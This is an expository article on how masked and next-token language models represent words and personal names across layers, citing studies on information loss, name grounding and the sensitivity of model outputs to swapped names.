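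Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalise networks for keeping details, so whether they shed them is an empirical question. Early support for the idea came from small networks that classified handwritten digits. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, recount later doubts that arose because the effect can depend on which nonlinear function the network uses, and because some networks generalise well without it. They then looked for the effect in large next-token models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, information about the output grew early in training, and information about the input shrank later. The 1-billion-parameter version went through the first stage but never compressed its input much. These results describe changes during training, whereas Voita and colleagues studied changes across the layers of a trained model.

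Measuring mutual information requires turning vectors into discrete categories. Earlier researchers had divided each neuron's range into bins, which works for a layer of 12 neurons but not for one of 512. Voita and colleagues instead gathered 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens and grouped their states at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They calculated how much information a state's cluster gives about its token. The estimate is high if every cluster contains occurrences of only one token, and lower if tokens such as "is" and "was" share clusters.

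### Losing a word and rebuilding it

In the next-token model, information about the current token fell steadily from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. By the top layer, the state at "Emily" mostly encodes a prediction of the token that follows.

In the translation encoder, information about the current token fell much less. The decoder still has to translate the word, so the word's identity remains useful in every layer.

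In the masked model, unlike the other two, information about the current token decreased through the lower layers and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these stages context encoding, in which the model blends the word with its context into a more general representation, and token reconstruction, in which the top layers rebuild the word's identity.

This recovery is possible because the state at one position can regain information about its own word from the states around it. A layer can't contain information about the input that the layer below it lacks, but that limit applies to all the layer's positions taken together.

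For this measurement every token was visible, so the right answer at each position was the token already there. Voita and colleagues ran a second test in which the visible token and the right answer differed. They corrupted sentences as in training and looked only at positions where a random token had replaced the original. Deeper layers held less information about the random token and more about the original. So the top layers build the model's best guess at the original token rather than just copying the input. That guess usually matches the visible token because most visible tokens haven't been replaced.

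Information about the surrounding words followed the opposite course. In the masked model, the identity of neighbouring words affected a state most at the second layer and less in later layers. Information about the word's grammatical role also faded towards the top. Rebuilding took larger changes for rare tokens than for common ones, which matters for names, most of which are rare.

### What it means for a layer to lose a word

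Critics of the bottleneck literature object that these estimates don't measure mutual information. A trained network is deterministic, so the same text always produces the same states. If different texts always produce different states, each state identifies its text exactly, and the true mutual information never falls. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) explains that the estimates depend instead on how the states are arranged in space and on the size of the bins. If the bins are larger than the gaps between groups of states, most states land in one bin and the estimate drops to nearly zero, although every state is still distinct. One remedy, developed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is to study networks with built-in noise, where the true mutual information can change from layer to layer.

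Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts get different states in next-token transformers. The network's components are smooth functions of its weights, so for any two different texts, the weights that give both the same last state form a set of zero volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and a finite number of training steps doesn't move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two texts with the same state. They also recovered exact texts from a layer's states at all positions, by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the state matched.

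The proof covers only models that read from left to right, though BERT's components are smooth in the same way. It is consistent with the result that equal target distributions require equal final states, because that result describes the lowest point of the loss, which training approaches but does not exactly reach. Two states can differ enough to identify their texts and still have a cosine of 0.9999. The proof does not apply to two tokens with exactly the same input vector, since swapping one for the other throughout a text would leave every state unchanged. "Emily" and "Michael" don't have identical input vectors in any real model, but the closer their vectors are, the smaller the difference the network starts with.

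A word "lost" at some layer is therefore still recoverable in principle, but the layer's states are no longer grouped by word. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) draws a similar conclusion about binned estimates in general. It finds that the true quantity is vacuous in deterministic networks, but that the fall in its estimate seems meaningful and is related to clustering. This makes the curves of Voita and colleagues more useful for studying embeddings, because comparing vectors by distance also depends on which states lie near each other.

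Voita and colleagues also tested the grouping directly. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most common. For each word, they collected 1,000 occurrences, plus 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens with the nearest input vectors. At each layer, they measured what share of an occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. This share would be about 10% if the states held no information about the word. The results closely matched the mutual-information curves, including the dip and recovery in the masked model.

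They illustrated the pattern with a plot of "is", "are", "was" and "were", four tokens with nearby input vectors. In the next-token model and the translation encoder, the four words became mixed as the layers went up. In the masked model they ended up in separate groups. The objective explains the mixing in the next-token model. Much the same words can follow "is" and "was", so a state that has to predict the next word gains little from keeping them apart. (The plot used t-SNE, a method that flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances, so it is weaker evidence than the neighbour counts.)

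### Does BERT rebuild words too?

The models of Voita and colleagues had half as many layers as the smaller BERT, and evidence from BERT itself is less clear. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 language models with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's states. One property was a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In the smaller BERT, a linear probe's accuracy on this task fell from 86% at the bottom to 67% halfway up, 56% at three quarters of the depth and 51% at the top, without recovering. The figures were almost the same for the smallest GPT-2, a next-token model, where accuracy fell from 84% to 53%. Probes for inflection, such as plural or past tense, stayed above 93% in BERT at every depth reported.

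The two tests measure different things. Voita and colleagues counted how often an occurrence lay nearer to its own word than to ten rivals. Li and Subramani tested whether one linear classifier could tell apart all the dictionary forms in a corpus, including rare ones, which accounted for most of its errors. States could form tight local groups by word and still be hard for such a classifier to sort. BERT's prediction head also transforms the encoder's last vector before scoring tokens, so some of the recovery may happen in the head. These explanations are untested. The recovery is well supported for the six-layer models, but it would be unsafe to assume that BERT's last encoder layer groups states neatly by word.

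### Hidden and visible positions

When the name is hidden, "Emily was convicted of fraud" and "Michael was convicted of fraud" are the same input, so the masked position has the same state in both cases, at every layer and in any network. That state is purely a prediction from the other words. When the name is visible, the two inputs differ, and the state at the name carries both the word and what the context suggests about it.

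BERT's training recipe gives the model a reason to keep the visible word. Among the tokens chosen for prediction, the recipe leaves as many unchanged as it replaces at random. When the model has to predict at a visible position, it must therefore judge whether the token there is genuine, as Wettig and colleagues point out in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022). Bayes' rule shows what a perfect model would conclude. Let $p$ be the probability of the visible token if the position had been a gap, and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the random replacements are equally likely to be any token, then

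$$P(\text{genuine})\approx\frac{p}{p+1/V}$$

Suppose $V$ is 30,000 and "Emily" has a probability of one in 1,000 at the gap before "was convicted of fraud". The visible "Emily" is then 97% likely to be genuine. If "apple" has a probability of one in a million in "my dog is apple", it is only 3% likely to be genuine, and the model should mostly ignore it.

When "Emily" or "Michael" is visible, the target distribution thus puts about 97% of its probability on that name. By the softmax argument, the final states at the two names must differ, even though both names fit the gap equally well. False semantic similarity between two masked positions is therefore not evidence that visible names in the same positions have similar states.

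By the same calculation, the visible "Emily" has almost the same target distribution in "Emily was convicted of fraud" and "Emily won the medicine prize", because "Emily" is by far the most likely answer in both. Predicting the token at that position again requires the final state to carry little information that distinguishes the crime from the prize. Any false similarity at visible names would then be between two uses of one name rather than between two different names.

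Only 3% of all positions in BERT's training are both visible and part of the loss, but the model can't distinguish them from other visible positions, so it has to treat them all alike. If training uses the mask token alone, as Wettig recommends, no visible position counts toward the loss, so nothing directly rewards the top layer for restoring visible words. Voita and colleagues used BERT's recipe throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether the recovery would happen without it.

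The training objective also determines how well newer models preserve a visible word. Some diffusion language models learn to restore text in which random tokens have replaced some of the original ones. *Know When to Hold 'em* (2026) tested such models on text with 10% to 40% of its tokens replaced. With the usual training loss alone, the models revised intact and corrupted tokens alike and were about as accurate at both, although the intact positions already held the right answer. Adding a training term for keeping correct tokens raised accuracy at intact positions by an average of 26.5 percentage points across three models and six collections of text, while accuracy at corrupted positions changed by less than 1.7 points.

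### Directions that only masks use

Some directions in the vector space are active almost only when the input contains masks. Meng and colleagues ran 5 million tokens of text through RoBERTa twice, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once with none. At each layer, they counted how many independent directions it took to capture 90% of the variation among the states. The masked text generally took more, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The gap was also clear in a model trained with BERT's mixture of masks, random tokens and unchanged ones.

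Meng and colleagues start their explanation at the bottom layer, where all masked positions share the mask vector, so their states vary in few directions. At the top, those states have to produce many different target distributions, which requires them to vary in many directions. They prove that attention alone couldn't create this variety if the masked states stayed within the directions that visible words use. The proof leaves out the small network in each layer and the connections that carry a state past a layer unchanged, so it supports the measurements but doesn't fully explain a real transformer.

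Part of the space therefore goes unused on ordinary text, which has no masks. Meng and colleagues' remedy, MAE-LM, removes the masked positions from the encoder's input, so the encoder processes only the visible words. A small decoder then receives their states, together with mask vectors for the missing positions, and predicts the hidden tokens. After training, users discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

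Meng and colleagues compared MAE-LM with a RoBERTa that they had trained on the same data. MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against RoBERTa's 85.2. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a passage, it got 81.1% of answers exactly right, against 78.3%. The gains were smaller for larger models, with GLUE averages of 89.3 and 88.9, though in that comparison MAE-LM was trained on only half as much data. The new encoder also closed the gap in the number of directions.

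One variant added the decoder but left the masks in the encoder, and it brought no gain, with a GLUE average of 85.1. Another also kept the masks in the encoder, but its decoder replaced their states with fresh mask vectors before predicting. It scored 85.9, which was most of the full improvement. The presence of masks in the encoder therefore seems to do limited harm, and making the encoder itself turn masked states into predictions does more harm.

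### A probe that works on both

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained small transformers on square boards of tokens instead of sentences. Each board had one or more objects on a uniform background, and each basic object was a fixed arrangement of nine tokens. The same token could occur in several objects, much as one word can occur in many phrases. The transformers had to restore boards on which some tokens were hidden.

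Ferry and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify which object a visible token belonged to from the model's state at that token. They then applied the same probe to masked tokens, where its accuracy rose in later layers and reached 100% at some attention steps. The model therefore encodes "part of object A" in the same way at hidden and visible positions. The model also uses this information. When the researchers replaced the part of a masked state that encoded object A with the part for object B, the model predicted the token object B would have had there.

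The states changed across layers much as they did in the masked model of Voita and colleagues. States of different tokens from the same object first moved closer together, while states of the same token in different objects moved apart. In the last layer, the states grouped by token again. Ferry and colleagues describe this as compression followed by unpacking. It also happened at visible positions, although the model could have passed those tokens through unchanged.

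Most of this is compatible with the findings on RoBERTa. A linear probe uses only a few directions, and masked and visible states can agree along those while differing along others. A probe trained on visible tokens is unlikely to give much weight to directions in which those tokens never vary. Ferry and colleagues found that one of the two strongest components of variation separated masked from visible tokens at most stages, while the probe for object membership still carried over from visible to masked tokens.

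On the boards, masked and visible states came to overlap at the last stage, whereas in RoBERTa the gap between them was larger in the deeper layers. Different training targets probably explain this. Once the board model has recognised an object and the position of the gap within it, usually only one token fits. The loss also covered the whole board, so a visible token had itself as its target. A hidden token and a visible copy of it therefore have nearly the same target distribution, so their final states should be nearly the same too. In a sentence, a hidden name has thousands of candidates, while a visible name has at most one likely answer, or no target at all if training scores only the masks. The overlap on the boards therefore probably doesn't extend to generic names, but the shared encoding of general properties, such as being the name of a person, may.

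### When the hidden word gives the better vector

For some purposes, the right vector to use is one that shows only what would fit. In *Semantic Frame Induction using Masked Word Embeddings and Two-Step Clustering*, Yamada, Sasano and Takeda (2021) wanted to group verbs by the kind of situation they describe, which linguists call a frame. The verbs "get" in "You may get more money from the basic pension" and "acquired" in "We have acquired more than 100 works" both belong to the frame of getting something. But "get" belongs to the frame of arriving in "We'll not get there before the rain comes", and to the frame of changing state in "The problem continued to get worse".

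With the verbs visible, BERT's vectors for "get" and "acquire" formed two largely separate groups, differing more by word than by frame. When Yamada and colleagues masked the verbs, sentences with the same frame moved together because their target distributions were similar. "Get", "receive" and "obtain" all fit before "more money from the basic pension", and many of the same verbs fit before "more than 100 works". In the gap before "there before the rain comes", likely verbs include "arrive" and "be". Which verbs fit a gap depends heavily on the kind of event, so a shared predictive role is a good sign of a shared frame. This is not true of names, because almost any name fits almost any event.

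Yamada and colleagues didn't discard the visible verb entirely. They mixed the two vectors:

$$v=(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{word}}+\alpha\,v_{\text{mask}}$$

The result is the visible verb's vector when $\alpha=0$ and the masked verb's vector when $\alpha=1$. Their best method first sorted each verb's sentences into senses, using only the masked vectors. It then averaged the mixed vectors within each sense and grouped the senses of different verbs. They chose $\alpha$ on 255 verbs and tested the method on 1,017 others, with 47,499 example sentences from FrameNet, a database in which linguists labelled the frames by hand.

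The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.7. The method produced 410 groups, close to the 393 frames in the database. It scored 64.4 out of 100 on the B-cubed measure, which combines how much of each sentence's group belongs to the sentence's true frame and how much of that frame the group contains. The best of three earlier systems scored 51.7 on the same data, and giving each verb its own group scored 48.7.

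Masking doesn't account for all of this improvement. When Yamada and colleagues grouped all the sentences in a single step, the best value of $\alpha$ was 0, so the masked vectors didn't help. Every two-step version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9, but the published results include no two-step run with the visible verb alone, which would show how much the masking added. That the best $\alpha$ stayed below 1 also suggests that the visible verb contributes something. "Lose" fits the gap in "You may ___ more money" about as well as "get" does, and only the visible word shows which is meant.

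## What the evidence on names shows

Almost any name fits almost any event, so the contexts around one character's name in a story should look much like the contexts around another's. Bruera and Herbelot tested this on 59 novels in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers* (2021). Their Doppelgänger test splits a novel in half, builds one vector per character from each half, and checks whether the two vectors for the same character can be matched.

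### Matching characters across a novel

The novels came from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Software replaced each character's names, such as "Mr. Darcy" and "Darcy", with a single label. From each novel, Bruera and Herbelot kept the characters mentioned more than ten times and, for comparison, an equal number of the most frequent common nouns.

To get BERT's vector for a character, they masked a mention, ran the sentence through the model and took the last layer's state at the masked position. They averaged these states over all the character's mentions in each half of the book. For each character in the first half, they ranked all the characters in the second half by cosine similarity and recorded the rank of the same character, with rank 1 being a correct match. They repeated this in the other direction, and tested the nouns separately in the same way. Because a ranking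 depends only on which vectors are closer than others, the high cosines between unrelated BERT vectors affect this test less than they would a direct comparison of cosine values.

Most nouns came first in their ranking. Characters came first less often, and many more of them ranked far down. The difference appeared in both sizes of BERT and every other model in the study.

The training loss gives a reason to expect this. Few nouns fit "the ___ barked all night", but any character's name fits "___ closed the door and sat down". An average over many such gaps mostly records that a person belongs there. BERT was also given only one sentence at a time. A reader who has followed the plot may know who closed the door, but no model could work it out from that sentence alone, so some of the failures are not due to how BERT learned.

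One of the other models, which has no layers and does not predict hidden words, also matched nouns better than characters. It counts the words within five positions of each mention and gives more weight to those that occur there more often than chance would predict. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in how novelists use names, and masked prediction reproduces a problem already in the text. It is unclear whether masked prediction adds confusion of its own, because BERT differs from the counting model in many other ways.

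Two further measurements fit this reading. Names had more nouns and verbs within two words of them than common nouns did, so the two kinds of word do appear in different contexts. Bruera and Herbelot also checked whether patterns of similarity in one half of a book, such as Darcy's vector being closer to Bingley's than to Lydia's, recurred in the other half. These patterns were less stable for characters than for common nouns in every model.

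Matching was worse in novels with more characters, and the number of characters was the strongest correlate of the results, ahead of the novel's length and how unevenly it mentioned its characters. Bruera and Herbelot conclude that the characters' vectors become more confused with one another as their number grows. Part of the correlation is automatic, though, because random guessing gives an average rank of 5.5 among ten characters and 20.5 among forty. The comparison with nouns avoids this problem because it used as many nouns as characters for each novel. However, the nouns were the most frequent in the book, while a minor character might have only a dozen mentions, and an average over a dozen sentences is noisier than one over several hundred.

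A harder version, the Quality test, matched each novel with its Wikipedia article. BERT did about as well as before and was still worse on characters than on nouns. The counting model now did better on characters, which Bruera and Herbelot call puzzling. So BERT had difficulty with names on both kinds of text, but that difficulty doesn't appear for every method on every kind of text.

### First names, surnames and "generic company names"

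The Doppelgänger test concerns context states at masked positions. For token vectors, the best evidence comes from Grindrod and Grindrod's *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025). They sorted the vectors of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's smaller version into 200 clusters using k-means, which puts each vector in the cluster whose average is nearest. RoBERTa, like BERT, uses a single table for input and output vectors.

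The researchers set aside 74 of the 200 clusters that held mainly word fragments or symbols, or only a handful of tokens. They inspected the rest by hand and listed 67 whose tokens seemed to share a meaning or topic. The five tokens nearest the centre of one cluster were "Michael", "John", "Emily", "Robert" and "David". Another cluster held surnames such as "Gonzalez", "Lopez" and "Cohen". A third, which they labelled "generic company names", had "Aurora", "Legacy", "Alliance", "Summit" and "Princess" at its centre.

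The dictionary meanings of these last five words have little in common. An aurora is a light in the sky, a summit is the top of a mountain or a meeting of leaders, and a princess is a person. But all five can be used in the same way, as the name of a firm, a ship or a housing development. This is false semantic similarity among words that, unlike "Emily", have plenty of meaning of their own.

Capitalisation is another possible explanation, and it clearly influenced the clusters. "Chocolate" was grouped with "Blue", "Green" and "Beer", while "chocolate" was grouped with "orange", "purple" and "tomato". Capitalisation may well be why "Summit" is not with lower-case words for mountains or meetings, but it can't explain why "Summit" is with "Aurora", because other capitalised words formed separate clusters, including one with "Director", "President" and "Chairman" and one with "Violence", "Terror"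 and "Chaos".

RoBERTa has one token for "Michael" after a space and another for "Michael" without one, as at the start of a text. The two were in different clusters, each with the matching versions of "John" and "Robert". The tokens can refer to the same people, but they fit different gaps because only one can follow a space. This resembles false dissimilarity, although vectors in different clusters may still be fairly close.

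Frequency is harder to rule out, because common tokens receive far more training than rare ones and Grindrod and Grindrod didn't compare words of equal frequency. Frequency alone would probably mix first names with equally common words of other kinds, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still affect which names end up together.

Their second study shows that the clusters also track meaning. It used lists of people's ratings of words for pleasantness, concreteness, the age at which people learn them, how taboo they are, and iconicity, the degree to which a word sounds or looks like what it stands for. For each cluster, Grindrod and Grindrod calculated how improbable its ratings would be if its words had been drawn at random from the vocabulary, and compared the result with 100,000 random draws of the same size. One cluster centred on "horrible", "bizarre" and "ridiculous"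 had 340 words with pleasantness ratings. About 79% of them had ratings below 4, on a scale that runs to almost 9, compared with 18% of all rated words.

Seventy-three clusters had an improbable distribution of at least one rating: 60 for concreteness, 36 for age of learning, 27 for pleasantness, nine for iconicity and six for taboo. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the taboo clusters, which had only one rated word each, and doubt the iconicity results because none of those clusters seemed to be about iconicity. They also warn that a cluster may reflect another property that is correlated with a rating, as frequency is with age of learning. Still, sorting by grammar or spelling alone would be unlikely to put so many unpleasant words together, and Grindrod and Grindrod take the results as evidence that RoBERTa stores word meanings.

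Either shared meaning or a shared predictive role could explain why the vectors for "horrible" and "terrible" are close, as with "cat" and "dog". "Aurora" and "Princess" don't share a meaning, so only a shared predictive role could explain why their vectors are close.

### When a name has a famous bearer

The cluster study found another group of names, with "Trump", "Obama", "Putin", "Tillerson" and "Clinton" at its centre. These are also surnames, but they were separate from "Gonzalez" and "Lopez", presumably because they appear in political news. A name that mostly refers to one well-known person has distinctive contexts, so a model can learn a lot about that person from them.

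Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found the same with first names. They gave language models a first name, alone or after a short phrase, and recorded the most likely next word. The results for GPT2-XL, a next-token model trained on web pages, included these:

| First name | Name alone | After "A new report from CNN says that" | After "A newly published biography of" |
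|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% |
| Hillary | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% |
| Marco | Rubio, 15.2% | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 10.8% | Netanyahu, 78.9% | Franklin, 61.3% |
| Elizabeth | a comma, 4.7% | Warren, 90.1% | Taylor, 17.1% |

"Donald" and "Hillary" were grounded names in every setting. Even after a phrase introducing the speaker's best friend, "Trump" was the most likely word to follow "Donald", at 34.1%. "Elizabeth" was generic on its own and became grounded only in the news. So whether a name is generic depends on both the name and the sentence. A common name can still be grounded. "Donald" was the 15th most common male name in the 1990 US census, but one Donald had received most of the attention in the news.

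The training text made a large difference. Given only a first name, GPT2-XL produced the expected surname for 50.7% of a list of people in the news. GPT, an earlier model trained on fiction, did so for none. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, did better on historical figures (35.9%) than on people in the news (14.1%).

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, using pairs of next-token models that differed only in their training text. One model in each pair was trained on text with real names. For the other, software replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. A label stayed the same within a document but not across documents, so a model could follow a person through one article without connecting that article to any other. The software missed 10–13% of the names, but the models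 trained on labels still answered factual questions at close to chance when they had no text to consult. Grounding thus depends on the same name recurring with the same facts across documents. The models trained on labels were better at using supplied text. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, one with 1.7 billion parameters scored 63.4 on TriviaQA questions, against 52.8 for its counterpart trained on real names.

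Remembering a passage can also narrow a model's guesses for a masked name, perhaps to one likely answer where thousands of names would fit. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, found that models guess masked names more accurately in passages from their training data than in other passages.

If grounding changes the target distribution, it should also change the states at the gap. Shwartz and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this. They had each model write 50 continuations of "[name] is a" for each of many names, and trained a classifier to tell from word counts which of two names a text was about. With GPT2-XL's texts, the average score was 0.97 for "Bernie", 0.92 for "Donald" and 0.87 for "Hillary", but only 0.55 across all names. They then masked the name in texts that GPT2-large had written about Hillary, Helen and Ruth, and computed BERT vectors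 for the masked texts. In a two-dimensional plot of these vectors, the Hillary texts separated from the others.

Shwartz and colleagues don't specify which of BERT's vectors they plotted. If they used the vector at the masked name, rather than one for the whole text, the plot is direct evidence that grounding separates the vectors at masked names. Either way, the word counts had already shown that the texts differed, so we can't tell from the plot how much of the separation comes from BERT predicting "Hillary" for the gap.

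A model's internal states can also hold detailed information about less famous names, at least when the names appear in the text. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the state at the last token of a name in a news story and trained a prompt to make the same model write out the whole name from that state alone. The names included places and organisations as well as people. The best models reproduced up to 65% of them exactly. One of those models reproduced only 9% of arbitrary three-token sequences, so the states hold something specific to names. How often a name occurred in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had. Grounding is probably a matter of degree, with "Donald" at one end and names that were rare in the training data at the other.

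### Swapping names

Shwartz and colleagues tested whether models that had received further training for specific tasks treat names as interchangeable. They wrote 26 question templates with slots for two names, filled the slots with pairs of same-gender names, and then swapped the names in each pair. A model that treated the names as interchangeable would choose the name in the same slot both times.

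RoBERTa-base, trained to answer questions on the SQuAD passages, changed its choice in 15.7% of the swaps, and in 51% on the five most sensitive templates. RoBERTa-large changed its choice in 9.8% of the swaps after the same training. After training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, it did so in 2.5%. Extra training on school reading tests reduced that to 0.2%. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that Winogrande helped because it contains many names used generically, though they didn't test this separately from its other features.

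Grounding explains some of the changes. For RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD, "Hillary" had the most changes, at 34.6%. "Emily" came second, at 19.6%, and first for another model, XLNet-large, although no famous Emily appears in the study's lists of people from the news or history. So even a name that seems generic can affect an answer.

Other tasks were even more sensitive to changes of name. *What's in a Name?* (Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaced the names in a text with up to 50 random alternatives of the same kind, and counted a prediction as stable only if none of them changed it. For BERT models that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, 86.8% of predictions were stable when company names changed. For models that corrected grammar, 75% were stable when people's names changed. Only 12.86% were stable for models that identified which expressions in a document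 refer to the same person. In one document, replacing the ambassador Chris Hill's name with "Sam Rusnock" led the model to treat him and Newt Gingrich as the same person.

The problem may be smaller than the last figure suggests. If each replacement independently had a 4% chance of changing the model's output, about 13% of the documents would have the same output after all 50 replacements. The test also counted any change in a long document. But the replacements had a large effect on accuracy too. The score for groups of expressions that included the replaced name was 76.5 with the original names, 60.9 with the worst replacements and 87.9 with the best.

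The cause is unclear. On the paraphrase task, accuracy was not strongly related to how often a company's name appeared in the task's training data. In grammar correction, the number of tokens in a name made no significant difference. A version of BERT trained to predict whole spans of hidden text was hardly more stable. In one revealing case, the grammar model deleted the unusual name "Injuin". BERT's vocabulary splits the name into "In" and "juin", and the model may have treated "In" as a preposition. Such names have no single token vector, so we can learn little about them from the vectors of "Emily" and "Michael".

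Balasubramanian and colleagues found almost no effect on SQuAD, where BERT's score went from 82.0 to 81.9. Shwartz and colleagues report 15.7% for RoBERTa-base, but each of their templates contains two names of the same gender, so the model has to keep track of who did what. An ordinary SQuAD question that mentions a person may ask for a date or a place, and the passage may contain only one plausible answer.

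Models also recognise some names more readily than others. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, trained BERT to find the names of people in news stories and then replaced those names in the test stories. The F1 score was 98.2 with the original names, 99.1 with common American names and 89.8 with Vietnamese names. It was 92.3 with American names that are also places or ordinary words, such as "Madison" and "Brown". The model still made few false identifications but missed more of the names. A human reader would accept any of these names in the same gaps, but a model learns predictive roles from its training text, and a name that rarely occurs there as a person's name may have a different role.

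### How close vectors can lead to different answers

These results are compatible with generic names having close vectors. A swap changes only visible names, which BERT's training favors distinguishing, and close vectors can still differ.

A classifier can treat two names differently even when their vectors differ only slightly. The output vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) from the rescaled four-token example have a cosine of 0.98. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate gives opposite answers for the two names. Cosine takes every direction into account, but training on a new task can put most of the weight on one of them.

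Later layers can also enlarge a difference. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, replaced the names in 341 school mathematics problems whose answers don't depend on them. Qwen2.5-7B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 18.2% of the problems, Llama-3-8B on 23.5% and Mistral-7B on 27.3%. When numbers were rewritten instead, as in "5 dollars" for "$5", the rates were 40–63%. These figures leave out problems that went from wrong to right, so they overstate any net loss of accuracy.

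Han and colleagues also converted the state at each layer into a provisional prediction and compared the original problem with its altered version. When the answer stayed right, the predictions remained similar throughout. When it changed, the differences tended to grow through the later layers. In Mistral-7B, the average difference for changed answers was about 1.7 times that for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times at the last layer. These averages also reflect rewritten numbers, so they don't describe names alone. But they illustrate how two inputs can differ little in the early layers and still lead to different answers, so a high cosine between two names doesn't guarantee that swapping them is harmless.

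### Current models

The three models in that study were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Newer and larger models often do much better, though results vary greatly by task. All of these models predict the next token, and the studies measure their answers, not the distances between their vectors.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short cases that called for a decision, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Changing the applicant from "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington", or making a similar demographic change, altered 2.2% of the decisions on average. Harmless edits to punctuation or single words altered about 5%, so the effect of the demographic changes was within the noise. The demographic changes altered no decisions by Claude Opus 4.6 or GLM-5, but with only about 100 cases per model, the test could easily have missed a true rate of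 2% or 3%.

Answers changed more often in a test of hospital triage. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-point scale, and changed the patient's gender and first name together. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the ratings changed. Gemini 3 Flash changed 11.7% of its ratings, but only 1% of its decisions in the test by Basu and Chakraborty. A five-point scale leaves more room for small shifts than a choice between two options, and a patient's gender can be medically relevant.

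Much of the variation in triage may be noise. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, which should leave the two versions of a case nearly identical, Gemini changed only 0.5% of its ratings. But Nemotron-3-Super, which had changed 43.8% with those details present, now changed 63.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed about 12% with or without the details, but the direction of the changes differed. The woman received the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man when name and gender were present, and equally often when they were removed. The overall rate of changes can therefore hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. The main test also can't isolate the effect of a name, because it changed gender at the same time.

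Names have no simple effect on factual recall either. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing invented personal names with real ones sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on the language and the model. Accuracy in English was largely stable across names of different origins. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) also found no uniform effect when tags replaced names and other identifying details. Removing a name hurts when the answer depends on knowing what the name refers to, as in a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science.

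Some of the strongest models still do worse without familiar names. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, tested whether models understand veiled insults in *Empresses in the Palace*, a well-known Chinese television drama. They renamed the characters consistently in 508 questions, leaving the dialogue, ranks and relationships unchanged. Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 67.9% to about 58% with each of two sets of new names. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on expert commentary about the same drama, scored 63.4% with the original names and an average of 64.1% with the new ones. Training on a task can therefore remove the dependence on familiar names.

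DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 61.8% to 56.7% with one set of new names and to 59.8% with the other. The choice of names changed its score by about three points, nearly as much as the average loss from renaming. Some of that loss may have occurred just because the new names were unfamiliar. Qwen3.8-Max lost almost ten points with each set, which is harder to explain unless it had been relying on what it had learned about the original characters.

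## Alike in meaning, related, or interchangeable

Names are an extreme case, because they share most of their contexts and have almost no meaning of their own. Ordinary words can be similar in several ways. "Sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing. "Coffee" and "cup" mean different things but often occur together. "Hot" and "cold" have opposite meanings but, like "Emily" and "Michael", fit many of the same gaps. A short distance between two embeddings could reflect any of these relations, and which one matters depends on the use. A program that suggests synonyms needs words with the same meaning, while one that sorts articles by topic can use the link between "coffee" and "cup".

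### What people rate as similar

Researchers often test word vectors by asking people to score pairs of words and then checking whether the cosines rank the pairs in the same order. The result depends heavily on what they ask people to score. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) criticised WordSim-353, the most popular set of ratings at the time. Its instructions asked for similarity but described the bottom of the scale as "totally unrelated" and told raters to count opposites as similar. The raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, a higher score than they gave "car" and "train". These scores measure relatedness, also called association, which covers any strong connection between two words.

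Hill and colleagues wanted ratings of similarity alone. Their instructions gave "cup" and "mug" as synonyms, "alligator" and "crocodile" as nearly synonymous, and "car" and "tyre" as related but not similar. Five hundred native English speakers rated 999 pairs, with about 50 people per pair. Nine hundred of the pairs came from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so a model couldn't do well just by telling related words from unrelated ones.

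People had little trouble with the distinction. When 100 other people rated the WordSim pairs under the new instructions, the average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.73 for pairs that earlier researchers had classed as similar or unrelated, but at only 0.38 in the set where the related pairs were not similar.

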